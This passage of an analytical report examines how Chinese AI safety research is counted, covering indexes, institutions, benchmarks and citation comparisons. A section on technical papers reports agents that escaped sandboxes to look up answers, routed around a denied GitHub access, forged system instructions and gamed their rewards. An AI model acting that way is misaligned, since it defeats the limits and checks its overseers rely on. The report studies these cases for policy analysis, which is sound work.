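These changes may be due to a new panel member and new indicators on military use and on how companies respond to safety incidents, rather than to Z.ai and DeepSeek becoming less careful. The list of companies may also change. DeepSeek didn't have one of the ten most capable models when the institute chose the companies, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced AI. If DeepSeek drops out and the other grades stay the same, the average Chinese score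 will rise from 0.74 to about 0.88.

The index omits six of SemiAnalysis's nine companies, so its Chinese grades describe three prominent developers and not the industry. The grades are also weak evidence of how often those three publish results, because the index's risk assessment indicators concern current flagship models. A company could test its flagship thoroughly, publish nothing about its other releases, and still get a good grade for risk assessment.

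Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they reveal about their models in general, including training data and computing power. A company can gain points without publishing any safety tests, so the index's scores for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which it first covered in 2025, are a poor substitute for a count of their safety disclosures.

### Safety findings inside capability papers

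Developers also disclose safety problems where few people would look for safety research. Alex Colville, an ASPI analyst, examined technical papers that Chinese companies published in 2026 and reported his findings in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*. Most of his examples come from accounts of how the companies built their models.

Colville was looking mainly for reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to raise its score on a task. The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Newer agents can look up the answers instead, and may try to do so by reaching websites outside their sandbox, the restricted environment in which developers train and test them.

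| Developer | What it reported | What its account left out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its model found another route to GitHub, a code-sharing site, after being denied access. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. | Colville calls it the most forthcoming of the developers |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during early tests | The model's tendency to leave its sandbox to look for answers |
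| Xiaomi and Z.ai | Agents used network access available in their sandboxes to look for answers elsewhere | No specific omission noted |
| Alibaba | Its Qwen3.8 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 both tried to leave a sandbox to get answers, GLM-5.3 more readily | Whether the attempts succeeded, which the researchers didn't measure |
| MiniMax | Its models gamed their rewards when writing proofs and acting as realistic chatbots | Whether they also tried to leave their sandboxes |

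A search for safety papers would probably miss most of these disclosures. ETO's classifier reads only titles and abstracts, and the abstract of a paper announcing a new model is unlikely to mention a crash during training. Concordia AI's staff are more likely to notice, since in October 2026 their newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods of limiting reward hacking. But a database of safety papers could reasonably leave out a report on a new model that has only a few paragraphs about such problems.

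In June, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking and how to reward coding agents reliably, whose title began "No silver bullet". The team concluded that reward hacking is unavoidable when developers keep training a model towards an imperfect objective. That conclusion bears directly on safety, but someone sorting papers by title could easily file the paper under software engineering.

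SemiAnalysis did search technical reports, so its researchers would have had a better chance of finding these passages, but it is less clear whether they would have counted them. A published jailbreak rate for a named model clearly fits SemiAnalysis's definition, but an account of an agent crashing a company's systems isn't obviously a safety-test result. It could be evidence of a dangerous capability or just a report of something that went wrong in training.

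The China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek's technical papers include a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk-control system had resolved the problem, but the China Media Project still jailbroke the model on DeepSeek's website. Audits of disclosure should count the published rate because they measure whether developers report their findings, even when they are unfavorable.

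Analysts can get three different results from the same document, depending on what they count. If a technical report describes eight sizes of a model and gives a jailbreak rate only for the largest, an analyst counting safety papers would probably leave the report out, one counting releases would record one disclosure out of eight, and one counting companies would include the developer among those that disclose.

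Colville's reading also makes it harder to rank the companies, because DeepSeek, which he found the most forthcoming about reward hacking, has the lowest grade of the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index. This may be partly because the index excludes anything published after 3 June. The index also covers matters such as governance and whistleblower protection, which a frank account of training problems doesn't address. Labenz had the impression that large, established Chinese technology companies were more inclined towards safety work than start-ups. That may be true of the work itself, but two start-ups, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have been among the more open companies in at least some respects.

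Colville's account consists of examples, so it can't show how often Chinese developers report such problems. Colville found that none of the papers described a model breaking out of a properly configured sandbox or causing a security incident in another organisation's systems. This is weak evidence that no such incident happened, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and developers choose what to put in their technical papers.

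Disclosures can also disappear after publication. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said included only those already public. It later removed the list and said that future findings would appear in state vulnerability databases. Two analysts applying the same rules could therefore reach different conclusions about Z.ai if one checked the site before the removal and the other after. If they saved a dated copy of every page, they could at least see why their conclusions differed.

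## Counts of institutions and safety tests

Government-backed institutions draft standards, test models built by others and meet foreign officials, but counts of papers or company disclosures include little of this work. Some analysts therefore count the institutions or the tests they run. Both are hard to count because institutions share staff and jointly set up new ones, and a "test" can mean a set of questions, a website that runs many sets, or a single round of results.

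### The search for counterparts to safety institutes

In late 2023, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes (AISIs), government-backed technical bodies that study the safety of advanced AI. The American one is now called CAISI. China had no such institute in 2024. That year, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of government-linked Chinese institutions that did similar work.

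The reviewers used open sources, starting with English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including Concordia AI's publications and a series by Matt Sheehan. They then searched Google and Sogou, a Chinese search engine, for two translations of "AI Safety Institute" and for 人工智能安全 (AI safety or security) combined with words for testing, standards or international cooperation. Finally, they ran similar searches limited to government websites.

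To be included in the review, an institution had to do technical research (including model evaluation), set standards, or promote cooperation. If it mainly did other things, the reviewers wanted more than one sign of safety work, such as two publications. Every institution also needed close ties to the government. These rules excluded most university and company groups, as well as bodies that only fund research.

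The reviewers found five institutions most promising as counterparts.

| Institution | What it is | Functions | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | All three | Evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed research institution | All three | Research, evaluations and cooperation |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed research institution | All three | Cooperation |
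| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Standards | Standards |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | Cooperation | Cooperation |

The functions show what kinds of work an institution does, but not how much. BAAI, like Shanghai AI Lab, has all three functions, but the reviewers recommended it only for cooperation, where they thought it had contributed most. The entries also don't show how the work changes. In February 2024, TC260 published testing guidance that encouraged companies to consider long-term risks, such as AI systems that deceive people or improve themselves. A later draft of a national standard dropped that language, but TC260 would count once under standards either way.

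An institution can also be important to AI safety in China without being among the "most promising." The reviewers considered the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) an undesirable partner because it is the country's main online censorship office. Yet the CAC reviews generative AI products before companies can offer them to the public, and the reviewers thought it was the body most likely to block a model over safety concerns. They had similar doubts about partnering with Peng Cheng Lab, whose researchers have published on AI safety, because of its links to the Chinese military.

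The total number of institutions depends on whether analysts count related ones separately. The review covers nine established bodies if CAICT and the two organisations it manages count as one, or 11 if they count separately. Three newer bodies, in Beijing, in Shanghai and online, bring the higher count to 14.

The newer bodies added few new people. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the Shanghai body is a partnership between a centre at Shanghai AI Lab and a city testing centre. Yi Zeng leads the Beijing institute, and its deputy director also runs CAICT's AI research institute. Zeng also announced the online body, the Chinese AI Safety Network, whose website the reviewers could find only in English.

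Because the reviewers used Concordia AI's publications to find institutions, any agreement between their list and Concordia AI's isn't independent confirmation. The Chinese-language searches reduce this problem, though they favour institutions that describe their work as 人工智能安全.

### A network that looks like a new institution

The list soon needed updating because the China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as apparently the government's equivalent of a safety institute. The association's Chinese name ends in 研究网络 ("research network"), which describes it better.

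Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the China AI Safety and Development Association for the Carnegie Endowment in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They found that the association was a coalition of existing institutions and mainly represented China abroad. It did not test frontier models itself, but three of its members, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI, had already done substantial work on evaluations. Its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua University, another member.

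Four of the five institutions in the table therefore belong to the association, if Tsinghua's membership covers its governance institute. Adding the association to the list raises the count to six, even if nobody has run an additional test. Replacing the four members with the association lowers the count to two, the association and TC260.

Counting members is also an imperfect measure, because membership doesn't show that an institution works on safety. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it might provide administrative support or represent the industry's interest in development.

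The association adds a recognised channel for talking to foreign institutes, so it would qualify under cooperation in the 2024 review. But a worldwide count that gives each country's institute one point would score the association the same as the British institute, which tests models itself. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations, so the problem arises outside China too.

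Safety commitments can be counted twice in the same way. In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance of China announced that 17 companies had agreed to a set of them. AI Frontiers reports that the alliance reissued these in 2025 with slight additions, and that DeepSeek, one of the original 17, was absent the second time. An analyst who only counted documents would record two sets of commitments and miss DeepSeek's absence.

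### More than 40 safety tests

Concordia AI published a survey of China's safety evaluations in September 2024. Its *2024 in Review* (2025) reported that its database contained over 40 safety evaluations and that at least three government-backed research institutions had published tests of frontier risks. The total doesn't separate tests of political content from tests of biological misuse.

The four tests below show how much a single entry can vary.

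| Test | Maker | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FlagEval's "safety and values" category | BAAI | Slander of the Communist Party and harm to the national image, but also help with cyberattacks and leaks of private information |
| AI Safety Benchmark, as launched in 2024 | CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance | Ethics, data security and content security, with some questions on hazardous chemicals and hostility to humanity |
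| MM-SafetyBench | Shanghai AI Lab | Whether a related picture, such as a bomb, makes a model more likely to answer a harmful request |
| SciSafeEval | Zhejiang University with partners in China and abroad | 31,840 questions on scientific hazards, including toxic compounds and viruses |

Sorting tests by risk would show more than a single total, but FlagEval and CAICT's benchmark each cover several risks. An analyst could list them under every risk they cover, but, as with full counting, the figures would then add up to more than the number of tests. A breakdown could also show changes over time, such as the growing attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse that Concordia AI noted among Chinese evaluators in 2024.

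Evaluation platforms are also hard to count. Shanghai AI Lab's OpenCompass ranks models on existing benchmarks, six of them about safety. These six include TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Adversarial GLUE, which measures resistance to attacks. Other groups created both benchmarks. An analyst could count OpenCompass as one test, as six, or as none if only original tests qualify.

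A safety test can also be a paper. SciSafeEval, for example, is a test published as a preprint, and Concordia AI's newsletter covered it among new technical papers, so adding a count of tests to a count of papers could include it twice.

A list of benchmarks also leaves out most of the testing that Chinese developers have to do by law. Developers must register a chatbot or image generator before launching it to the public, and registration requires a safety/security assessment against a bank of questions. Regulators also get access to the model to check its performance. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 systems. Counting each assessment as a test would give a total roughly seven times Concordia AI's figure.

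That larger total would mostly measure compliance with the government's priorities. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms covering 31 categories of risk, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the question bank contains 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

Developers must test every model the rule covers, so a high number of assessments would show that the rule applies widely, not that developers are increasingly worried about frontier risks. But a count that excludes the assessments would miss tests for some harms that foreign safety institutes would recognise.

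### Which benchmarks their makers kept using

A list of launches doesn't show whether anyone still runs the tests. Jeffrey Ding revisited three prominent Chinese benchmarks in 2025 to find out, in *Abandoned?*, from his ChinAI newsletter.

| Benchmark | Maker | Launch | Latest update Ding found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCLUE-Safety | SuperCLUE, a benchmarking group | September 2023 | January 2024 |
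| FLAMES | Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University | November 2023 | December 2023 |
| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance | April 2024 | May 2025 |

A list of launches would include all three benchmarks, but only CAICT had published new results for its benchmark in the previous year. SuperCLUE was still updating its other benchmarks at least weekly, but had posted nothing more about this one on its website.

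Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh. In December 2024, SuperCLUE and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security had released a separate security benchmark that included jailbreak tests. Developers can also run a published benchmark after its maker stops updating it, so the test can remain in use. Three prominent benchmarks are too few to estimate how many of Concordia AI's 40 are still active.

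Even a benchmark's launch date can be uncertain. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* dates FLAMES to May 2024, apparently from a revised version of the FLAMES paper, although it uses the original month for MM-SafetyBench. A timeline based on the later date would show FLAMES as new when its code had already gone five months without an update.

CAICT has continued its benchmark, but the subject changes from round to round. In the last quarter of 2024, it tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, against various attacks. The results published in May 2025 covered only hallucination. Ding inferred that the benchmark's scope was shrinking, and repeated the point in a later issue.

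He corrected himself in 2026, after finding he had missed CAICT's detailed assessments of models that write code. According to ChinAI, CAICT published results for 15 models in July 2025, rating one as "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. If a specialist who follows the benchmark can miss a round like this, a survey of dozens of tests will probably miss more. A follow-up therefore needs to check the maker's reports as well as its website and code.

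One company's models can dominate the result, as they can in counts of model releases. Eleven of the 15 models (73%) were at medium or high risk, but nine of the 15 belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. The other six came from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

CAICT's 2026 programme is broader still, with tests ranging from the safety of smartphones with AI to the use of AI agents for security work. A count of research on making AI itself safe would probably exclude the agent tests, because they concern AI as a security tool. CAICT invited companies to register for evaluations in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. Because companies choose whether to register, and a good result can help them sell their products, the ones that take part may not be typical.

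These rounds have two weaknesses as a measure of trends. They cover different subjects, so analysts can't compare their results. CAICT also anonymises most results, so outsiders usually can't follow a model or company from one round to the next. For example, one report says that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under certain attacks. Without the name, outsiders can't check whether the developer later fixed the problem.

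Concordia AI's own testing is better suited to measuring change. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform, launched with a report for the third quarter of 2025, that tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide. The platform might be a single entry in a list of tests, but it covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control separately. This let Concordia AI report in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

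Results from repeated tests are hard to compare when the method changes. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July 2026, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Analysts would need scores for the same older models under both versions to tell how much of any difference from earlier reports comes from the models and how much from the new version.

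## Whether the counts show quality, and how China compares with the United States

A count gives a careless paper the same weight as an important one. To judge how good Chinese safety research is, Concordia AI has looked at awards and rankings, and ETO publishes citation averages. These indicators reflect reputation or attention, which depend on more than quality.

### Awards and rankings

In 2024, Concordia AI checked whether the anchor authors in its 11 key groups had won major research honours. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that eight groups had at least one such person. In six groups, an anchor author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at one of nine leading machine-learning conferences. In seven, an anchor author was on Stanford University researchers' list of highly cited scientists, which covers roughly the top 2% in each field. Five groups must therefore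 have had both. Concordia AI concluded that the groups' future safety research was likely to be high quality.

The honours are weak evidence of the safety papers' quality. The Stanford list used citations up to the end of 2022, and Concordia AI's database starts in April 2023, so no paper in the database could have counted towards a place on the list. The awards could date from any point in a career. A professor might qualify through a decade of work on machine translation and then supervise mediocre safety papers.

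The measure also favours large groups, because a group needs only one honoured anchor author to qualify. If each anchor author had a one-in-four chance of holding an honour, a group with one anchor author would qualify 25% of the time and a group with five 76%. There is no matching figure for American safety groups, or for Chinese AI groups that work on other subjects, so eight out of 11 might be typical of any set of established laboratories.

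Concordia AI itself calls these "incomplete and lagging metrics". They do show that established researchers, not only newcomers, supervise safety work in China. The Center for AI Safety named a ByteDance paper one of the best of 2023, which is more direct evidence of quality because it judged a safety paper. But that is a single paper, written by researchers in the United States.

### Citations per article

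A citation shows that a later author thought a paper worth mentioning, whether to build on it, use it as a tool or correct a mistake in it. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, American safety articles from 2019 to 2024 average 48.1 citations, 35% more than the Chinese average of 35.5. Australia, which few people would consider the world leader in AI safety, has a higher average than either, at 50.9.

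A few famous papers can greatly raise the average number of citations. The Almanac has a separate table for the most-cited tenth of articles, so readers can see how large this effect is.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Share of the country's articles in the most-cited tenth | 13.9% | 13.5% |
| Citations per article within that tenth | 235.3 | 171.8 |
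| Citations per article outside it | 17.9 | 14.2 |

Chinese articles are almost as likely as American ones to reach the most-cited tenth. About 70% of the gap between the two countries' average citations per article comes from how many citations the articles in that tenth receive. Tsinghua University has 145 articles there, more than any other organisation, and they average 163 citations. Carnegie Mellon University has 126, which average 366. The United States is well ahead in very highly cited papers, but the gap between the two countries' ordinary papers is only about four citations.

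Age explains part of the gap, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. If each country's output grew evenly at the rates in the Almanac, 55% of the Chinese articles came out in 2023 or 2024, compared with 40% of the American ones. If every article gathered citations at the same constant rate, American articles would have had 26% more citations on average by the end of 2024, and 18% more by the end of 2025, just because they were older. Age could therefore account for between half and three quarters of the 35% gap, though real papers don't gather citations so steadily.

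Citation counts also depend on the size of a field. A paper on adversarial examples can draw citations from thousands of later papers on the same subject, while a paper on power-seeking has far fewer papers that might cite it. ETO's averages combine these subjects, so they partly reflect which subjects each country's researchers choose.

China does better in AI research as a whole than in AI safety. Hung found that it had recently taken the lead in high-impact AI publications. In safety, the Almanac credits the United States with 30% of the most-cited tenth of articles and China with 16%. Hung divides credit for joint papers and the Almanac doesn't, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. China publishes a smaller share of the world's safety articles than of AI articles overall, so it has fewer chances to produce a highly cited safety article.

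### Who cites whom

Researchers tend to cite work from their own country, a habit known as home bias. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *One Venue, Two Conferences*, measured this at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They started with 9,460 papers from 2012 to 2021 and identified where the authors worked. Removing papers from multinational companies and papers with authors in more than one region left 1,792.

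Zhao and colleagues conclude that Chinese and American authors under-cite each other. American papers made up 60% of this set but received 34% of Chinese authors' citations, while Chinese papers made up 34% of the set but received 9% of American authors' citations.

A region's share of the set is a poor guide to the share of citations it should receive, because authors could also cite older papers and papers from outside NeurIPS. American papers made up 60% of the set but received only 41% of American authors' own citations, so it is too harsh to fault Chinese authors for citing them less than 60% of the time. Comparing the two countries directly is fairer. Chinese authors cited American work almost as often as Americans did (34% against 41%), but American authors cited Chinese work less than half as often as Chinese authors did (9% against 21%).

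Zhao and colleagues discarded 43% of the papers because they couldn't find the authors in AMiner, a Chinese database, which probably left too many Chinese papers in the set. But wider studies show a similar imbalance. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers science in general, found that both countries strongly prefer domestic research, but that China cites American work far more than the United States cites Chinese work. In AI, *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that Chinese papers get half or less of their citations from abroad, while American papers get more than half.

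*China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) describes research by Qiu and colleagues, who found that American researchers cite Chinese scientists' papers less than papers from other countries, even after controlling for quality. On this evidence, usefulness can't be the whole reason American authors cite few Chinese papers, though it may be part of it. A high share of domestic citations doesn't prove favouritism. When a country publishes many more papers, it also has many more authors who could cite them, so the domestic share can rise even if nobody's preferences change.

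These habits could produce a gap as large as ETO's. Suppose there are 175 American safety papers for every 100 Chinese ones, as in the Almanac, each paper cites the same number of others, and authors have the same habits as at NeurIPS. The average American paper would then receive about 1.6 times as many citations from the two countries as the average Chinese paper. The actual ratio in the Almanac, which includes citations from everywhere, is about 1.35.

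Counting only citations from third countries would remove each side's preference for its own work. The count still wouldn't be neutral, because researchers in other countries tend to favour American research over Chinese research, although their attitude to Chinese work has improved.

### Where Labenz's comparison comes from

Volume is easier to compare than quality, but Labenz's comparison of the two countries is weaker than it looks. He explains in The Cognitive Revolution that, for a figure to compare with Concordia AI's 50 to 60 papers a month, he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and a second AI model how many safety papers came out each month in the United States or the English-speaking world. Both answers came with the caveat that the number depended on what he wanted to count, and both gave a range from 50 to a couple of hundred or perhaps a few hundred.

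Labenz offers this as a rough comparison and says that counting papers isn't a great measure anyway. He concludes that American output is definitely higher, by a multiple but not by a factor of ten.

His range of 50 to 300 papers a month for the English-speaking world doesn't support "definitely". At the low end, China is level or slightly ahead, and at the high end, the English-speaking world produces five or six times as many papers as China. The two models' agreement adds little evidence, because they probably learned from much of the same text and could share the same mistakes. Neither gave a list of papers to check.

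The two figures being compared also cover different things. Concordia AI's figure follows written rules, while the AI models' estimate has no stated definition and may include Britain, Canada and Australia as well as the United States. ETO applies the same rule to both countries, but it covers a far broader subject.

### A Western count by similar rules

The closest Western equivalent to Concordia AI's database is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It counts 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 2.6 a month. Delaney, Guest and Williams read the posts on the companies' websites and ran a program to find preprints with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then judged each paper from its title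 and abstract, reading further if unsure.

| | Concordia AI | Delaney and colleagues | Labenz's English-speaking figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work | A substantial Chinese contribution | First author at one of three companies, or a paper on a company's website | The United States or the English-speaking world |
| Subject | Safety of frontier models, including watermarks and deepfake detection | Developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm | Not defined |
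| Selection | By hand | By hand, with a keyword search of preprints | Two AI models' estimates |
| Period | From April 2023 | January 2022 to July 2024 | Mid-2026 |
| Papers a month | 50 to 60 by mid-2026 | 2.6 on average | 50 to a few hundred |

Comparing 2.6 a month with Concordia AI's total for the same period does not show that China was ahead. Concordia AI counted papers from a whole country, where most of the key groups are at universities, while Delaney and colleagues counted papers from three companies. Delaney and colleagues also left out systemic safety, which Concordia AI includes, so they would not have counted Chinese papers on watermarking.

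A fair comparison would need the same definition, sources, months and authorship rule for both countries. It would also need to cover the same kinds of institution, since adding American universities and non-profits to the three companies would raise the American total. The searchers would have to put equal effort into both countries, which is hard to arrange. A team that spent a week searching for American papers would probably miss more than Concordia AI's staff miss in China. Even a keyword search can miss relevant papers, and Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version because errors in their code had excluded some.

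The easiest fair comparison would be to apply their method to three Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, over the same 31 months. They have published their code and list of papers, so most of the extra work would be reading Chinese websites. The first-author rule could leave out many joint papers in both countries, because the first author is often a university student. The rule would affect China more if Chinese companies do more of their safety research with universities than US companies do.

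One bilingual team could make a wider comparison by applying Concordia AI's rules to papers from both countries in a single recent month. The team would have to decide how to classify joint papers, and might list them separately. If the true American figure were 150 papers, the team would have a manageable total of a little over 200 to classify. Reviewers could then grade a sample with names and employers removed. That would test quality without relying on fame or citations, although reviewers might still recognise well-known work.

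Delaney and colleagues' breakdown by topic is already useful.

Interpretability made up 24% of the papers from the three companies but only a small share of Concordia AI's 2024 list, partly because that list excludes work on small models. Chinese researchers were also publishing on other subjects where the three companies produced little or nothing. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the companies on multi-agent safety, the risks from AI systems interacting with one another, though DeepMind had published on multi-agent systems in general. By May 2024, groups at Fudan and Tsinghua had published on aligning and attacking multi-agent systems.

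Unlearning is a less clear case. The three Western companies published two papers on it in 31 months, and Concordia AI's 2024 report mentions three from China. But two of those three came from ByteDance's American team, so analysts who classify papers by location would count only the third, from Fudan.

### Do Chinese papers match Western ones?

Labenz thinks Chinese safety research now matches American research, at least in subject. He says basically every Chinese paper he names has a direct American counterpart. He pairs the Chinese paper on self-replication with Palisade Research's experiments, *Evaluation Faking* with Anthropic's work on models that detect when they are being tested, and *DeceptionBench* with Apollo Research's studies of deception.

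The titles and dates support a modest version of this claim, that Chinese researchers work on the same problems as Western ones, sometimes within months of them. However, Labenz chose the papers to show the resemblance, and he says he hasn't studied one of them, *SafeSeek*, which looks for the parts of a language model responsible for safe behaviour. Similar titles don't show that the experiments are equally good. To compare *Evaluation Faking* with Anthropic's work, for example, a reader would have to check whether each study could distinguish a model that recognises a test from one that just behaves inconsistently.

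His most striking example is the unpublished method for switching off a model's dangerous components. He saw it presented in July 2026, the same month that Anthropic and the American company AE Studio published a similar method called GRAM. The Chinese team can hardly have copied a paper that had only just appeared. But GRAM builds on gradient routing, a method public since October 2024, so both teams may have started from that. Without a Chinese preprint, outsiders can't check this or compare the results.

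The influence seems to run mainly from West to East. At the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua in July 2026, Labenz saw presenters name Apollo, Palisade, Redwood Research and the British government's AI Security Institute as inspirations. Close parallels between Chinese and Western work could therefore come from Chinese researchers who follow Western ideas quickly, as well as from a field that produces its own. This doesn't make the Chinese work poor, since most research builds on someone else's.

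A better test would be to pick Western papers at random and look for Chinese counterparts, which would expose gaps that a list of Chinese papers can't. Analysts would need to allow for when each subject emerged. For example, Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three companies on controlling untrusted AI systems, so a lack of Chinese papers on that subject in mid-2024 wouldn't have shown that China was behind.

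### Is the work less mature?

In October 2025, AI Frontiers judged China's AI safety ecosystem "far less mature" than America's, in both research and policy. It said Chinese evaluators had previously done little on strategic deception, AI systems that carry out research on their own, or the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The same article described Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests of frontier risks as a significant step forward. The tests used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw them as closer to American and British tests in the risks they covered and their methods.

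Specific papers give this judgement some support, but they also suggest it may have quickly become outdated. The self-replication paper and *Evaluation Faking* came out before the lab's tests, so some Chinese work on such risks already existed, though it was limited. Five of the eight published papers that Labenz names appeared in October 2025 or later.

Two of these papers show the kind of follow-up that a more mature field produces. In November 2025, *When Alignment Fails* described ways to make robot-control models fail by disturbing their inputs. Five months later, the same group published a defence, *STRONG-VLA*, which first trains a model to withstand disturbed inputs and then trains it on its tasks. The group found that much of the protection survived the second stage. It would be a stronger sign of maturity if other groups tested the defence and tried to break it.

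Careers in AI safety are a weaker point for China. ChinaTalk reports that there is no established career path outside underfunded doctoral programmes and a handful of jobs. A country can still publish many papers under these conditions, because students need publications, but it is harder to build up experienced researchers if most of those students then move to other work.

### Whether companies treat safety as compliance

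*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains two accounts that seem to conflict. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that China's leading AI developers generally treat safety as an obligation to comply with government rules rather than a research priority of their own, and he found loss of control largely absent from their priorities. Paul Triolo describes a maturing field and says that Shanghai AI Lab increasingly approaches safety as an engineering problem.

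Graylin and Triolo can both be right, because Graylin's remark is mainly about companies and Triolo's example is a government-backed laboratory. *R²AI*, the Shanghai paper on making AI resistant and resilient, fits Triolo's description of the lab but provides no evidence about companies. Both accounts rely heavily on conversations and presentations at one conference, so neither shows how common either attitude is.

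Company papers are a better test. Graylin says that regulators focus mainly on information security and politically sensitive content. If companies did only what regulators wanted, their research should focus on the same topics. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, which warns that AI agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". This warning goes beyond content control, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek is worried about severe risks, because customers also want agents they can trust.

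Another case is a security framework for OpenClaw, an AI agent that was briefly a craze in China. Researchers at Tsinghua and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, published it as the authorities were responding to the agent's risks, according to AI Safety in China. The paper is technical work on agents, but it also addressed an official concern. As regulators take up more of the risks that researchers study, it will be harder to tell from a paper's subject why a company published it.

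A company's organisation chart can mislead too. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) says the department grew out of a data team. The work the article describes is mostly finding, generating, cleaning and quality-checking data for ByteDance's models. The department may also do safety research, but its name is weak evidence that it does.

American companies also have mixed motives. Delaney and colleagues list reputation, regulation and usefulness as reasons for a company to do safety research. The largest group of papers they found, at 39%, was about improving how models learn from human feedback, which can also make a chatbot more helpful to customers. Compliance may explain which subjects Chinese companies choose, but readers have to check the experiments to judge the quality of the research.

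## Work that leaves no paper, and how to estimate what a database misses

A database of papers can miss work because the searchers overlooked a paper, because the researchers made the work public in another form, or because they kept it private. A method borrowed from ecology can estimate how many papers the searchers overlooked. Outsiders can't check or count work that was kept private, so analysts can only consider how much a lack of publications indicates about whether it exists.

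### Published but not found

A search can miss a paper even when the database contains it. Ewald et al. (2022) examined 265 references that were in medical databases but that searches had missed. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references the searches found, and 28% dated from before 1991, compared with 17% of those found.

A paper's age hardly matters in a field as young as frontier AI safety. Missing abstracts could matter to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), because its classifier would have to judge those papers by their titles alone. Articles in Chinese journals are a separate problem because ETO has lost access to the main database that holds them.

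### Public, but not in a paper

The Shanghai talk that Labenz saw in July 2026 was called *Toward Decoupling Capability Growth from Risk Growth*, and his team found no preprint for it. It was about mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the slide included a claim that operators could switch off or remove the harmful experts, and Labenz guessed that the paper was "still to be published".

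He was probably right. On 20 October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues described REX, a method for moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove before releasing a model. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, is a co-author. Their paper, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, concludes that in REX "capability growth and risk growth are decoupled", which is almost the title of the talk. REX could still be a different project from the same laboratory, because Zhou has argued since 2024 that capability and safety should rise together, and his colleagues may all use similar phrases.

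The paper gives details that are missing from the slide. The team tested REX on one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which originally scored about 81% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge.

| Version of the model | Score before further training | Score after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Experts removed, no other treatment | 63% | Not given |
| Standard unlearning method only | 42% | 79% |
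| Experts removed, plus the unlearning method | 32% | 43% |

Removing the experts was not enough by itself. Most of the initial drop came from the unlearning method, which the team used to clean up what remained. The removable experts did more to make the drop last, since a model treated only with the unlearning method recovered nearly all its hazardous knowledge during ordinary further training.

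The paper also helps show whether this work arose independently of GRAM, the similar American method. REX shares a training rule with a 2025 method from some of the researchers behind gradient routing and GRAM, so the Chinese and American work has common roots. But Jin and colleagues apply their method to models that have already finished initial training, whereas the earlier work builds the separation in from the start.

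A count made in August would have left this work out, and one made in November could include it under October. Delays like this lower the latest totals in any growing field. Suppose output doubles every 15 months, roughly as Concordia AI's figures imply, and every paper appears three months after the researchers finish the work. Each month, 13% fewer papers would then appear than studies are finished. A constant delay wouldn't affect the growth rate.

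Someone who searches for the talk's title may still miss the published paper, because the two titles have few words in common.

#### Z.ai's ledger

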